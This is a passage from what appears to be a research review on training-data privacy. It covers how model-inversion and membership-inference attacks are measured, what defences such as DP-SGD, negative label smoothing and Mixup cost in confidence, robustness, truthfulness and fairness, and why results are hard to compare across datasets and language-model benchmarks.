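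Smith and colleagues conclude that the standard evaluator understates leakage from models that rely on visible features. That is plausible, but the score of 0.901 could also be inflated. The second evaluator and the adversarially trained target probably rely on similar features, and Ho and colleagues attribute false positives to that kind of overlap. A third network, FaceNet, measures how far reconstructions are from real photographs of the target. Its average distance was 0.849 for the adversarially trained model and 0.806 for the undefended one. This difference is too small to support the large difference found by either evaluator. Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluator as the truth, and deciding between them would require people to look at the faces.

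### How both findings can be true

The score can overstate what one attack recovered while understating what a better attack could recover. Suppose an attack makes 100 reconstructions of faces from a defended model. The evaluation model accepts 15, but people recognise the target in only eight. A better attack on the same model also makes 100 reconstructions, and people recognise the target in 25. The first attack's score of 15% is nearly twice the 8% that people recognised, but well below the 25% they recognised from the better attack.

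This example is invented because neither paper combined the two corrections. Ho and colleagues used published attacks without adapting them, and Smith and colleagues did not use a multimodal or human judge. But some of the gains from adaptation are probably real. For negative label smoothing, the FaceNet distance fell from 1.217 to 0.796, which is about the same as for the undefended model under the standard attack. The second evaluator's score also rose, from 0.069 to 0.476. False positives specific to the standard evaluator would be unlikely to produce all three changes.

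### What happens to the rankings

The ranking of the defences changes with the method used to judge the reconstructed faces. Ho and colleagues re-scored four defences on ResNet-101 models trained on FaceScrub. RoLSS removes a shortcut connection between layers near the end of the network, and TTS first trains with the connection and then removes it.

| Defence | Task accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy, evaluation model (%) | Attack accuracy, multimodal judge (%) |
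|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.86 | 84.69 | 28.68 |
| RoLSS | 92.98 | 43.47 | 19.46 |
| TTS | 94.16 | 42.52 | 18.44 |
| TL-DMI | 92.51 | 34.17 | 25.09 |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21 | 16.56 | 10.54 |

TL-DMI is the second-best defence by the usual score, lowering attack accuracy by 50.5 points. It is the worst of the four by the judge's score, with a fall of 3.6 points, little more than the variation from rewording the question. Ho and colleagues suggest that TL-DMI makes the target model's features less like the evaluation model's. Misleading pictures would then transfer less well between the two models, so the usual score would fall even if the faces were nearly as recognisable as before. A high Δ, the ratio of the fall in attack accuracy to the fall in task accuracy, could reflect the same effect.

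Changing the attack can change which defence leaks least. In the ResNet-152 results on FaceScrub, negative label smoothing leaks least under the standard attack, but TL-DMI and MID both leak less than it does under the strongest one. MID is also the most accurate model in that table, and only TL-DMI leaks less under the strongest attack. On CelebA, however, MID is less accurate than the undefended model and leaks more under the strongest attack (0.781 against 0.695).

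The two corrections therefore conflict, since negative label smoothing does better under the multimodal judge and TL-DMI does better under the adapted attacks. The papers use different models, so their results can't simply be combined. Even the same nominal setup can give opposite results. Struppek et al. and Smith et al. both ran PPA against ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. Struppek et al. measured an attack accuracy of 92.0% for MID and 45.4% for BiDO, while Smith et al. measured 39.1% for MID and 75.4% for BiDO. The task accuracies of the two groups' models also differ by four to five points, which suggests that the groups implemented or tuned the defences differently.

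## What costs does test accuracy fail to show?

Negative label smoothing lowers test accuracy on FaceScrub by only three or four points, and MID sometimes raises it. But test accuracy is an average over held-out pictures of people in the training set. It doesn't measure how the model responds to a stranger's face, how easily someone can trick it, or whether its extra mistakes fall mainly on one group, so a defence can do damage in all these ways and still have high test accuracy.

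### Confident answers about strangers

A face-recognition model matches every face to someone in its training set, even if the face belongs to a stranger. Systems that use such models usually reject strangers by their low confidence, which is the probability of the model's top answer. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured confidence on photographs of people outside the training set. These are their results for ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub, with attack accuracy under PPA:

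| Defence | Test accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) | Mean confidence on strangers | Strangers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.39 | 85.93 | 0.42 | 19.44 |
| BiDO | 92.54 | 49.40 | 0.60 | 23.00 |
| MIDRE | 90.60 | 23.33 | 0.88 | 27.80 |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21 | 16.00 | 0.90 | 97.55 |

The last column uses a separate threshold for each model, set to accept 95% of the pictures of known people. With BiDO and MIDRE, an operator who adjusts the threshold lets in only a few more strangers than before, but one who keeps the old threshold could let in many more. With negative label smoothing, even the adjusted threshold accepts almost every stranger. A stricter threshold would keep out more strangers but would also turn away more known people.

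This overconfidence is part of the reason the defences work. An inversion attack starts from random faces that don't belong to anyone in the training data. In an undefended model, the target's probability is high only near the target's real face, so following increases in probability leads the search towards that face. In the three defended models, the probability is also high for many other faces. The search soon reaches one of them, the gradient shrinks, and the attack stops at the wrong face. Zhang and colleagues trained eight versions of each defence with similar test accuracy, and the versions that were more confident on faces of people outside the training data leaked less, with correlations from −0.91 to −0.96.

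To test whether confidence affects the attack directly, they used temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities:

P(k) = exp(o_k / T) / Σ_j exp(o_j / T)

Here o_k is the score for person k. If the scores for three people are 8, 4 and 0, the first person's probability is 98% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 4. Changing T doesn't change the order of the scores, so test accuracy stays the same. Raising T from 4 to 35 for defended models lowered confidence on strangers from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. (The paper's introduction gives 24% instead of 29%.) Conversely, making an undefended model more confident cut attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

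Anyone who has the model's weights can rescale its scores in this way, so a white-box attacker can easily remove protection that comes from overconfidence. Everyone else still gets unreliable answers about people outside the training data.

Overconfidence doesn't explain all of the protection. When the defended models were no longer overconfident, attack accuracy was still six points below the undefended model's 90%. TL-DMI held attack accuracy to 25.89%, although its confidence on strangers was 0.48, only slightly above the baseline. BiDO+, a variant of BiDO that also trains on photographs of strangers, lowered that confidence from 0.60 to 0.22 and raised attack accuracy by only three points.

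### Mixup as an alternative

Zhang and colleagues propose Mixup, an established training method that blends pairs of pictures and their labels:

blended picture = λ × picture A + (1 − λ) × picture B

blended label = λ × label A + (1 − λ) × label B

The weight λ is random, and a parameter α controls its distribution. At a low α, one picture dominates most blends, while a high α gives more even ones. With α = 2.5, Mixup lowered attack accuracy on the FaceScrub model from 85.93% to 10.93% and test accuracy by 1.75 points. Confidence on strangers fell from 0.42 to 0.27. On CelebA, attack accuracy fell from 73.26% to 19.01% and test accuracy by 4.11 points. Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset, architecture and attack.

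The protection seems to come from blending the pictures. Ordinary label smoothing also softens the labels but does not change the pictures, and attack accuracy with it was 86.27%, about the same as with no defence.

The 10.93% figure is probably too favourable. Zhang and colleagues chose α on the same dataset and architecture that produced this figure, although they kept the same α for all the other tests. They also ran only standard attacks. When Smith and colleagues adapted the attack to Mixup, as they had for other defences, attack accuracy rose from 48.8% to 90.6% on FaceScrub and from 25.6% to 66.8% on CelebA. The adapted attacks reached 96.9% against the undefended FaceScrub model, so Mixup reduced their accuracy there by about six points.

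Smith and colleagues used a much weaker setting, α = 0.4, so their result does not refute the one for α = 2.5. But Zhang and colleagues found that Mixup leaves the attack with small gradients, and one change in the adapted attacks, a larger step size, may overcome that. Nobody can tell how private the stronger setting is until someone runs an adapted attack on it.

### Privacy and adversarial robustness

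An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to make a model give the wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, measured it for several inversion defences. The table shows ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub, with a maximum change of 0.0005 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

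| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| BiDO | 0.928 | 0.780 | 0.847 |
| MID | 0.950 | 0.391 | 0.770 |
| TL-DMI | 0.911 | 0.190 | 0.000 |

MID lowered test accuracy by only 0.8 points but robust accuracy by 12.9 points. TL-DMI lowered test accuracy by 4.7 points and robust accuracy to zero.

The practical harm is smaller than these figures suggest. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. At 0.031, a size researchers commonly use, robust accuracy was zero for every model, including the undefended one. The results at 0.0005 are more useful as evidence of what the models have learned.

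Torp and colleagues explain the pattern with "non-robust features", details that help a model classify pictures but are too faint for people to notice. A model that relies on them can be accurate, but tiny changes to a picture can make it misclassify that picture, and an attack that recovers these features does not produce a recognisable face. On this account, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI protect faces by making the model rely more on such features, not by reducing how much information it holds about the training pictures.

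Several of their experiments support this. They changed BiDO's settings so that, by BiDO's own measure, the model's internal representations depended much less on the input, but the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time. When they deleted more than 97% of the pixels in every training picture, attack accuracy was 59.2%, slightly below the 63.4% for an undefended model of similar test accuracy. They also trained ten models, rewarding a randomly chosen half for using non-robust features. Attack accuracy averaged 6.5% for those five models and 84% for the five ordinary ones.

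To measure the relation, they fitted a formula that predicts attack accuracy from test accuracy and from robust accuracy at three sizes of change. They used 18 models, either undefended or defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. The pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.952. A good fit is weaker evidence with four predictors and so few models. Torp and colleagues also found that the relation did not hold for defences that interfere with the attack's gradients.

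Smith and colleagues tested the formula on 32 other models, including ones trained with negative label smoothing, Trap-MID, MIDRE, Mixup and adversarial training. It predicted their leakage poorly. They then refitted it on 16 models with the original defences and changed how they measured leakage. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and measured attack accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

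| Formula and measurement | Pseudo-R² on the 32 models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula, standard attack and evaluator | 0.317 | 0.343 |
| Refitted, standard attack and evaluator | 0.598 | 0.281 |
| Refitted, adapted attacks | 0.655 | 0.205 |
| Refitted, second evaluator | 0.701 | 0.164 |
| Refitted, adapted attacks and second evaluator | 0.740 | 0.156 |

Two thirds of the rise in pseudo-R² from 0.317 to 0.740 came from refitting the formula, and the rest from better measurement. The second evaluator may also have improved the fit artificially, because it favours adversarially trained models, which are the most robust in the set.

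Even the best version of the formula has a typical error of about 16 points of attack accuracy, so measuring robustness can't replace running an inversion attack. The formula also gives no stable estimate of how much robustness is lost as privacy improves. Torp and colleagues estimated that lowering attack accuracy by one point goes with a loss of 5.4 points of robust accuracy at a change size of 0.0005, but their 95% interval ran from 2.9 to 58.3. It is still unclear whether a practical defence can avoid this loss. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Mixup lost only 9.1 points of robust accuracy at the same change size, so it would be a strong candidate if it still protected privacy against adapted attacks.

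DP-SGD may also reduce robustness. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) proves an upper limit on a small private network's loss under adversarial changes, and this limit rises with the amount of noise. The actual loss could stay well below the limit, but in the paper's simulations it rose with the noise for some groups of data.

### More false statements

For language models, Ramesh and colleagues tested whether differential privacy makes the text less truthful. They fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when its original training data were collected. The model then wrote an article for each of these titles. A second language model split each article into separate claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. The table gives the average share of claims that the real article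 supported:

| Fine-tuning | AI articles (%) | Science articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning without privacy raised the score on the AI topics by nearly five points, but fine-tuning with an ε of 8 did not raise it. The private models had mostly failed to learn the new facts but still produced full articles. Both private models described a video game when given the title "AlphaEvolve", the name of a Google AI system. The non-private model correctly described an AI model but got its purpose wrong. Scores on older Wikipedia topics hardly changed, so private fine-tuning did little harm to GPT-J's existing knowledge.

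Automatic fact-checkers make mistakes, so five computer science graduate students also rated claims on 30 of the AI topics from the model without privacy and the model with an ε of 16. For the 15 topics on which both models had scored at least 50%, the average truth rating fell from 0.51 to 0.43 with privacy, and the share of claims supported by the source fell from 0.54 to 0.32. For the other 15 topics, the truth rating was low for both models (0.18 without privacy and 0.17 with it), and the share of supported claims fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The sample is small, but the human ratings and the automatic score were both lower with privacy.

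VaultGemma, which Google trained privately from the start, shows a larger gap. On the science topics, 39.5% of its claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which is larger than VaultGemma but shares its mixture of data. VaultGemma trails both by about 11 points, so private training probably accounts for much of the gap. GPT-2 scored almost the same as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, even though it predates all of those articles.

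Perplexity, a common measure of language models, did not reveal the problem. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low when a text is easy to predict. Ramesh and colleagues calculated it on the articles the models had written, and the private models often scored lower, which is supposedly better. A fluent sentence about an invented video game can be as predictable as a true one about software. This comparison doesn't show whether loss on unseen human-written text, a different measure, would have detected the errors.

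Noise also spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, some of which lead to false statements. Repeating a fact in the training data doesn't always overcome the noise. In a separate test, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. With an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

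### Unequal losses across groups

Average accuracy can also hide a large loss for a small group. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed this for DP-SGD in 2019, with models that classified faces by gender and age and models that judged the sentiment of tweets. According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025), the 2019 paper attributed much of the effect to clipping, because examples from under-represented groups tend to have larger gradients, so clipping reduces their influence more.

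Xu and Chen derive a similar result for a two-layer network. The part of their upper limit on a group's loss that comes from privacy is proportional to

1 / (Λ × γ × F)

where Λ falls as clipping removes more of the group's gradients, γ is the group's share of the training data, and F is the strength of the group's distinguishing features divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Halving a group's share doubles this part of the limit. A group can also do badly without being small if its features are faint. On handwritten digits, Xu and Chen's private model mostly misclassified the badly written ones.

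The inequality doesn't appear in every dataset. Demelius and colleagues trained small networks on six datasets with an ε of 5, at first using the settings that worked best without privacy. Overall accuracy fell on all six, and the accuracy gap between two groups widened significantly on four. One of the four was Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, where the groups were men and women. The gap in AUC also widened on four datasets, but not the same four. It widened on a set of employment records where the accuracy gap had not changed, but not on Adult. An evaluator who reports only one of these measures can miss a real difference.

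An earlier paper had suggested that the problem mostly disappears when developers tune the settings for private training. Demelius and colleagues found that tuning raised overall accuracy on all four datasets but removed the extra accuracy gap on only one, a set of criminal records called Compas. A very strict ε can also narrow the gap by making a model equally inaccurate for everyone.

The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) warns that differential privacy can widen performance gaps between demographic groups in medical models. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) tested random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found that the accuracy lost to differential privacy varied between groups and datasets. The loss also depended on which technique the developer used to make the model fairer.

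Leakage can also differ between groups, and correcting this can lower accuracy further. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) modifies DP-SGD to even out the risk between groups. On handwritten digits and face photographs, ordinary DP-SGD lowered accuracy by about 2%, and the modified version lowered it by about another 2%.

### Computation and public data

Some defences preserve accuracy by using more computation, as SELENA does with its 25 sub-models. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for every example, which takes more time and memory than computing one gradient for the batch. It also works best with very large batches and long training like VaultGemma's.

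DP-SGD also needs more tuning than ordinary training. On their smaller datasets, Demelius and colleagues tried 128 combinations of settings for ordinary training and 384 for DP-SGD, because they also had to choose among three clipping thresholds. Giving both methods the same number of trial runs may therefore put DP-SGD at a disadvantage, but if DP-SGD gets more runs, the accuracy comparison doesn't reflect the extra computation.

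Developers can recover much of the lost accuracy by training a network on public data first and using private data only for fine-tuning. This works less well when the two datasets differ. Xu and Chen trained networks on upright CIFAR-10 pictures without privacy protection, then fine-tuned them on rotated ones with an ε of 3. A ResNet-18 was 91% accurate with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees, 43% at 45 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. They did not report results for the same fine-tuning without privacy protection, so some of the fall may come from the change of task. The result at zero rotation is unusually favourable because the "public" and private pictures came from the same collection.

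Many published results have a milder form of this advantage, because researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and fine-tune on CIFAR-10, which both consist of photographs of everyday objects and animals. Medical images are a harder test. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares starting points for private fine-tuning on chest X-rays, with an ε of at most 1 and 120,068 test images from five collections. It concludes that the kind of pretraining data matters more than the training objective. A hospital with no suitable public data may therefore lose more accuracy than results on everyday photographs suggest.

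## Why are defences hard to compare across datasets and tasks?

Suppose one group tests a defence on chest X-rays and another tests a different defence on photographs of everyday objects. Their results depend on the defences, but also on the data, the network each group started from, the attack, and the scales used to measure accuracy and leakage. Any of these other factors can affect the results more than the choice of defence.

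### The same change on different scales

A loss of three percentage points matters more for an accurate model. From 95% accuracy, it raises the error rate from 5% to 8%, an increase of 60%. From 75% accuracy, it raises the error rate from 25% to 28%, an increase of only 12%. A paper can make this visible by reporting the relative increase in error:

relative increase = (defended error − baseline error) / baseline error

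Measuring a defence's effect by the relative increase in error rate exaggerates small changes near perfect accuracy. A fall from 99.9% to 99.7% triples the error rate but adds only two mistakes per thousand inputs. Using this measure also assumes that perfect accuracy is reachable, although some datasets contain wrong or ambiguous labels that no model could predict.

A second correction allows for guessing. An accuracy of 55% is poor with two classes and respectable with 100. The corrected score is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that the model achieves:

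corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

On ARC-C, the set of harder science questions, VaultGemma scored 26.45% and the non-private Gemma 3 1B scored 38.31%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. VaultGemma's raw score is about 70% of Gemma's, but its lead over guessing is only about a tenth as large. When scores are corrected so that guessing earns 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%, the two models score 1.9% and 17.7%. However, corrected scores are unreliable near chance. The test has about 1,200 questions, so VaultGemma's raw score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, nearly as large as its 1.45-point lead over guessing.

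The same formula works for attacks. A random guess about membership is right 50% of the time, while a random guess at one of the 530 people in FaceScrub is right about 0.2% of the time. An attack accuracy of 60% corrects to 20% for membership inference, which is the attacker's advantage, and to about 60% for model inversion. This puts both attacks on a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't make them equally harmful. At a corrected score of 20%, model inversion produces recognisable faces of about a fifth of the people in the dataset, while membership inference guesses membership correctly 60% of the time.

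Random guessing gives a true-positive rate equal to the false-positive rate, so evaluators can compare an attack with chance by subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate or by dividing by it. An attack with a true-positive rate of 3% at a false-positive rate of 1% and one with 2.1% at 0.1% both beat guessing by two percentage points, but their ratios are 3 and 21. The second attack's positive predictions are much more likely to be correct, which the subtraction doesn't show. However, the ratio can make an attack look strong even if it identifies very few people in the training data.

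Some papers might instead report the share of the excess leakage that a defence removes. By that measure, lowering attack accuracy from 70% to 60% is as good as lowering it from 52% to 51%, though the second change could easily be noise. Like the ratio Δ, the measure becomes unreliable when its denominator is small. Corrected figures are useful alongside the raw ones but can't replace them.

### Leakage falls as examples per class grow

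Datasets also leak by very different amounts before anyone applies a defence. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, found a simple relation between leakage and the number of training examples in each class. They derived it from a simplified model:

1. Each class has a true centre, and its records scatter around that centre in a normal distribution.
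2. Training consists of averaging the S training records of each class.
3. The model classifies a new record by how closely it aligns with each class average.
4. The attacker sees this alignment score for a record and its own class, and guesses whether the record was part of the average.

Including a record shifts the class average by an amount proportional to 1/S. The attacker doesn't know the other training records, and they make the score vary by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The shift relative to the variation is therefore proportional to 1/√S. For large S, the paper proves that

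TPR − FPR ≈ K × φ(z) / √S

Here z is the threshold for the chosen false-positive rate, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and K depends on the record and tends to be larger for records far from their class centre. Four times as many examples per class would halve the attacker's advantage over guessing.

To test this on real networks, Tobaben and colleagues took an image network pretrained on a large public collection, trained only a new last layer on each of six datasets, and attacked the results with LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best-fitting formula was

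log₁₀(TPR − FPR) = −0.627 log₁₀(S) + 0.300 log₁₀(C) − 0.173

where C is the number of classes. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the coefficient for S was −0.506, almost exactly the −0.5 of the simplified model. With 10 classes and 100 examples in each, the right-hand side is −1.254 + 0.300 − 0.173 = −1.127. The predicted lead is 10^(−1.127), or 7.5%, and the true-positive rate is 7.6%. With 1,000 examples per class it falls to 1.9%.

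The next table compares the formula's predictions with measured rates. The first four rows come from the data used to fit the formula, so they show only how well it fits. The last two are Carlini and colleagues' results for networks trained from scratch.

| Dataset and training | Classes | Examples per class | Predicted TPR at 0.1% FPR (%) | Measured TPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon, last layer | 2 | 256 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
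| PatchCamelyon, last layer | 2 | 65,536 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, last layer | 10 | 128 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, last layer | 100 | 128 | 12.9 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 10 | 2,500 | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 100 | 250 | 8.5 | 27.6 |

The formula also predicted leakage fairly well for a different pretrained network, but it badly underestimates leakage from networks trained from scratch, where every weight is trained on the sensitive data. Carlini and colleagues' attack was also stronger because it queried the network with altered copies of each picture.

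Even when only the last layer is trained, the number of classes and their sizes don't fully explain the differences between datasets. With two classes of 32 examples each, the formula predicts a rate of 9.5% for any dataset, but the measured rate was 8.0% on PatchCamelyon and 0.7% on photographs of cats and dogs.

These differences limit what a defence can appear to achieve, so the same defence could look nearly useless in one paper and excellent in another. On PatchCamelyon with 65,536 examples per class, the undefended model's rate is 0.2%, and a perfect defence could lower it only to 0.1%. On CIFAR-10 with eight examples per class, the undefended model's rate is 46%.

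A large dataset protects the most exposed people much less than the average person. On PatchCamelyon, at a false-positive rate of 10%, going from 16,384 to 65,536 examples per class lowered the attack's average true-positive rate from 11.8% to 10.5%, close to the 10% that guessing would give. The rate for the most exposed record fell from 77% but was still 49%. Tobaben and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that lowering the true-positive rate to the limit for an ε of 1 at this false-positive rate takes 160 examples per class on average, but about seven million for the most exposed record. Even then, other attacks might exceed the limit.

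### Classes, labels and model size

More classes usually mean more leakage. In the formula, multiplying the number of classes by ten doubles the attacker's lead if the number of examples per class stays the same. Chen and colleagues trained the same network on the same CIFAR-100 pictures, labelled either with the usual 100 classes or with broader groups. Metric MIA, their threshold attack on the model's confidence, was 82.0% accurate with 100 classes and 74.7% accurate with the broader groups. They attribute the fall to the model's shorter list of output probabilities, which gives an attacker less information. But merging classes also puts more examples in each class, which should itself reduce leakage, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

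Wrong labels increase leakage, because the model has to memorise them. When Chen and colleagues corrupted 10% of the CIFAR-100 labels, the same attack's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.5%. Two papers that clean a dataset differently may therefore start from different levels of leakage.

Leakage also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, the attack was 65.2% accurate against a small four-layer network and 83.9% accurate against ResNet-34. However, larger models do not always leak more. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models and attacked them with LiRA. With the training set fixed at about 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more. When the training set grew in proportion to the model, as developers usually arrange it, leakage varied irregularly with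 model size. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights, 0.547 for 489 million and 0.654 for 604 million.

Repeated passes over the data also increase average leakage. Hayes and colleagues trained two models with 44 million weights each, one for a single pass over a full dataset and the other for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. At the lowest false-positive rates, though, the second pass did not help the attacker, so the measured harm from repetition depends on which of the two usual measures of leakage is used.

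### What public pretraining changes

Public pretraining can make differential privacy appear not to reduce accuracy. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) compare published ImageNet results in *Position*, a critical review of the practice. Without public data, the best private model had an accuracy of 39.4% at an ε of 8. With pretraining on four billion images from the web, a private model reached 86.8% at an ε of 1. The best non-private model trained only on ImageNet reached at least 86.7%. Measured against that model, differential privacy seems to lower accuracy by 47 points without public data and not at all with pretraining. A fairer baseline for the pretrained private model would be the same pretrained network, fine-tuned on ImageNet without differential privacy.

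The gain may also depend on overlap between the public and private data. Researchers often use ImageNet as the public dataset and CIFAR-10 as the private one. Every CIFAR-10 class also appears in ImageNet, so private training mainly adapts the network to smaller images. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that progress on such tests is very informative about private learning. They cite a large model trained on web images that was 59.6% accurate on PatchCamelyon without fine-tuning, where guessing gives 50%.

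The non-private models that Tobaben and colleagues fine-tuned show a similar contrast. Starting from the same pretrained network, the models reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with eight examples per class and 85.6% on PatchCamelyon with 65,536 per class. Part of that difference may be because the medical task is harder.

"Public" data may also be sensitive. People post contact details for one purpose without expecting a model to learn them, and others upload information about them without asking. ImageNet includes pictures of children and nudity. Tramèr and colleagues, like VaultGemma's developers, therefore object to calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was private. They also note that the largest pretrained models don't fit on a phone or laptop, so users must send private inputs to a provider, and ε doesn't measure this loss of privacy.

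Pretraining changes measured leakage as well as model accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 with ones pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned. Metric MIA's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 58.2% with pretraining, but that of Quantile MIA, which predicts how a non-member would score, fell only from 81.1% to 72.6%. Fine-tuning therefore looks like a strong defence under Metric MIA, even though Quantile MIA still detects much of the leakage.

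### Flawed membership tests for language models

For a classifier, an evaluator can split a dataset at random, train on one half and keep the other as non-members. Outsiders can't do this with a finished language model. Many researchers therefore collected likely members from older web pages and non-members from pages published after the model's training cutoff. An attack can separate the two groups by their dates, topics or vocabulary even if the model has memorised nothing.

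Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers that guess membership without querying the model. These outperformed the best published attacks on all eight evaluation datasets. On WikiMIA, which compares Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 with pages from after 2022, the best attack had a true-positive rate of 43.2% at a false-positive rate of 5%, while a classifier that only counted words reached 94.7%. On a set of scientific papers, guessing "member" for any paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later found 10.6% of members with no false positives, about twice the best attack's rate.

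Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, found the same fault in six datasets that more than ten papers had used. They recommend splitting the data randomly before training, inserting unique random sequences into the training data, or fine-tuning on a random half of a small dataset. If none of these is possible, evaluators can try to correct for the differences statistically.

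Removing duplicates after a random split can make members and non-members differ. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two near-identical rare documents. If both land in the training set, a developer who removes duplicates keeps one. If both land in the held-out set, a filter that compares held-out documents only with the training set keeps both. Near-duplicates are then more common among non-members, and word counts can partly tell the two groups apart. The developer should remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it.

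*CheckMIABench* avoids a distribution mismatch between members and non-members by using models whose developers published the training order and saved intermediate versions. For a given version, members are texts the model had already been trained on, and non-members are texts scheduled for later. Because the order was random, both come from the same distribution. As expected, blind classifiers did no better than chance at telling them apart.

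### How well current attacks do

On this clean test, six published attacks were also indistinguishable from chance against Pythia, a family of open language models. None of the six trains extra models to learn how a text scores when it is not in the training data. Stronger attacks do find a signal, but it is small for a document that the model was trained on once.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, compared two versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, trained on unusually similar data. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's training in the original order but replaced some of the text. They had matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and a coin toss decided which document of each pair to insert. They then compared the resulting model with the released one, which had seen the same data apart from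 the replacements.

For new documents inserted once, comparing the model with its exact twin gave an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. No real attacker would have that twin. Using a model retrained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745, while using the public version from before this training stage gave 0.603. The best attack without a second model reached an AUC of 0.566.

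The result varied greatly with the type of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the comparison with the twin found 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Training on some papers also made the model better at predicting other papers it had never seen, and this effect was larger than the effect of membership. An evaluator whose non-members come from a different field could therefore mistake better predictions on a subject for evidence of membership.

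Fine-tuned models leak far more, because developers often train them several times on a small dataset. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with its public original at the words it predicts wrongly. Among these words, fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of the correct one if the text was in the training data. The table shows how widely results vary:

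| Source | Model and training | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CheckMIABench* | Pythia, pretraining, six attacks | 0.487–0.513 | 0.6–2.5 |
| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, one exposure, exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8 |
| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, all weights fine-tuned on news | 0.993 | 82.6 |
| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, LoRA fine-tuning on the same news | – | 1.5 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. It appears to protect GPT-2 very well, but with the larger Llama-2-7B, the attack still found 17.6% of members (examples in the training data), compared with 99.0% after full fine-tuning. A fair comparison also needs both models' performance on new text, since a model that learns less from its data will usually leak less.

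Fine-tuned models are also vulnerable to two other attacks. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for its attack across six datasets. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.774 against a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on clinical notes.

### Why language-model studies measure copying

If a membership attack is near chance on the undefended model, a defence cannot measurably reduce the attack's success. Partly for this reason, studies of language models often measure verbatim extraction instead, with tests like the one on VaultGemma. These tests don't require a set of non-members, and they directly measure the harm that worries authors and people whose details appear in the data.

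Extraction and membership inference measure different things. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA, a membership inference attack, most strongly identified as members, and 713 of them were members. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A model can therefore pass an extraction test and still reveal membership.

A general language model has no single task whose accuracy could measure its utility. Perplexity on unseen text takes little compute to calculate and is sensitive to small changes, but it can miss false statements. It also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so comparing models that do this differently requires a measure such as bits per byte. Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, but they are noisier, and the score from random guessing is often high.

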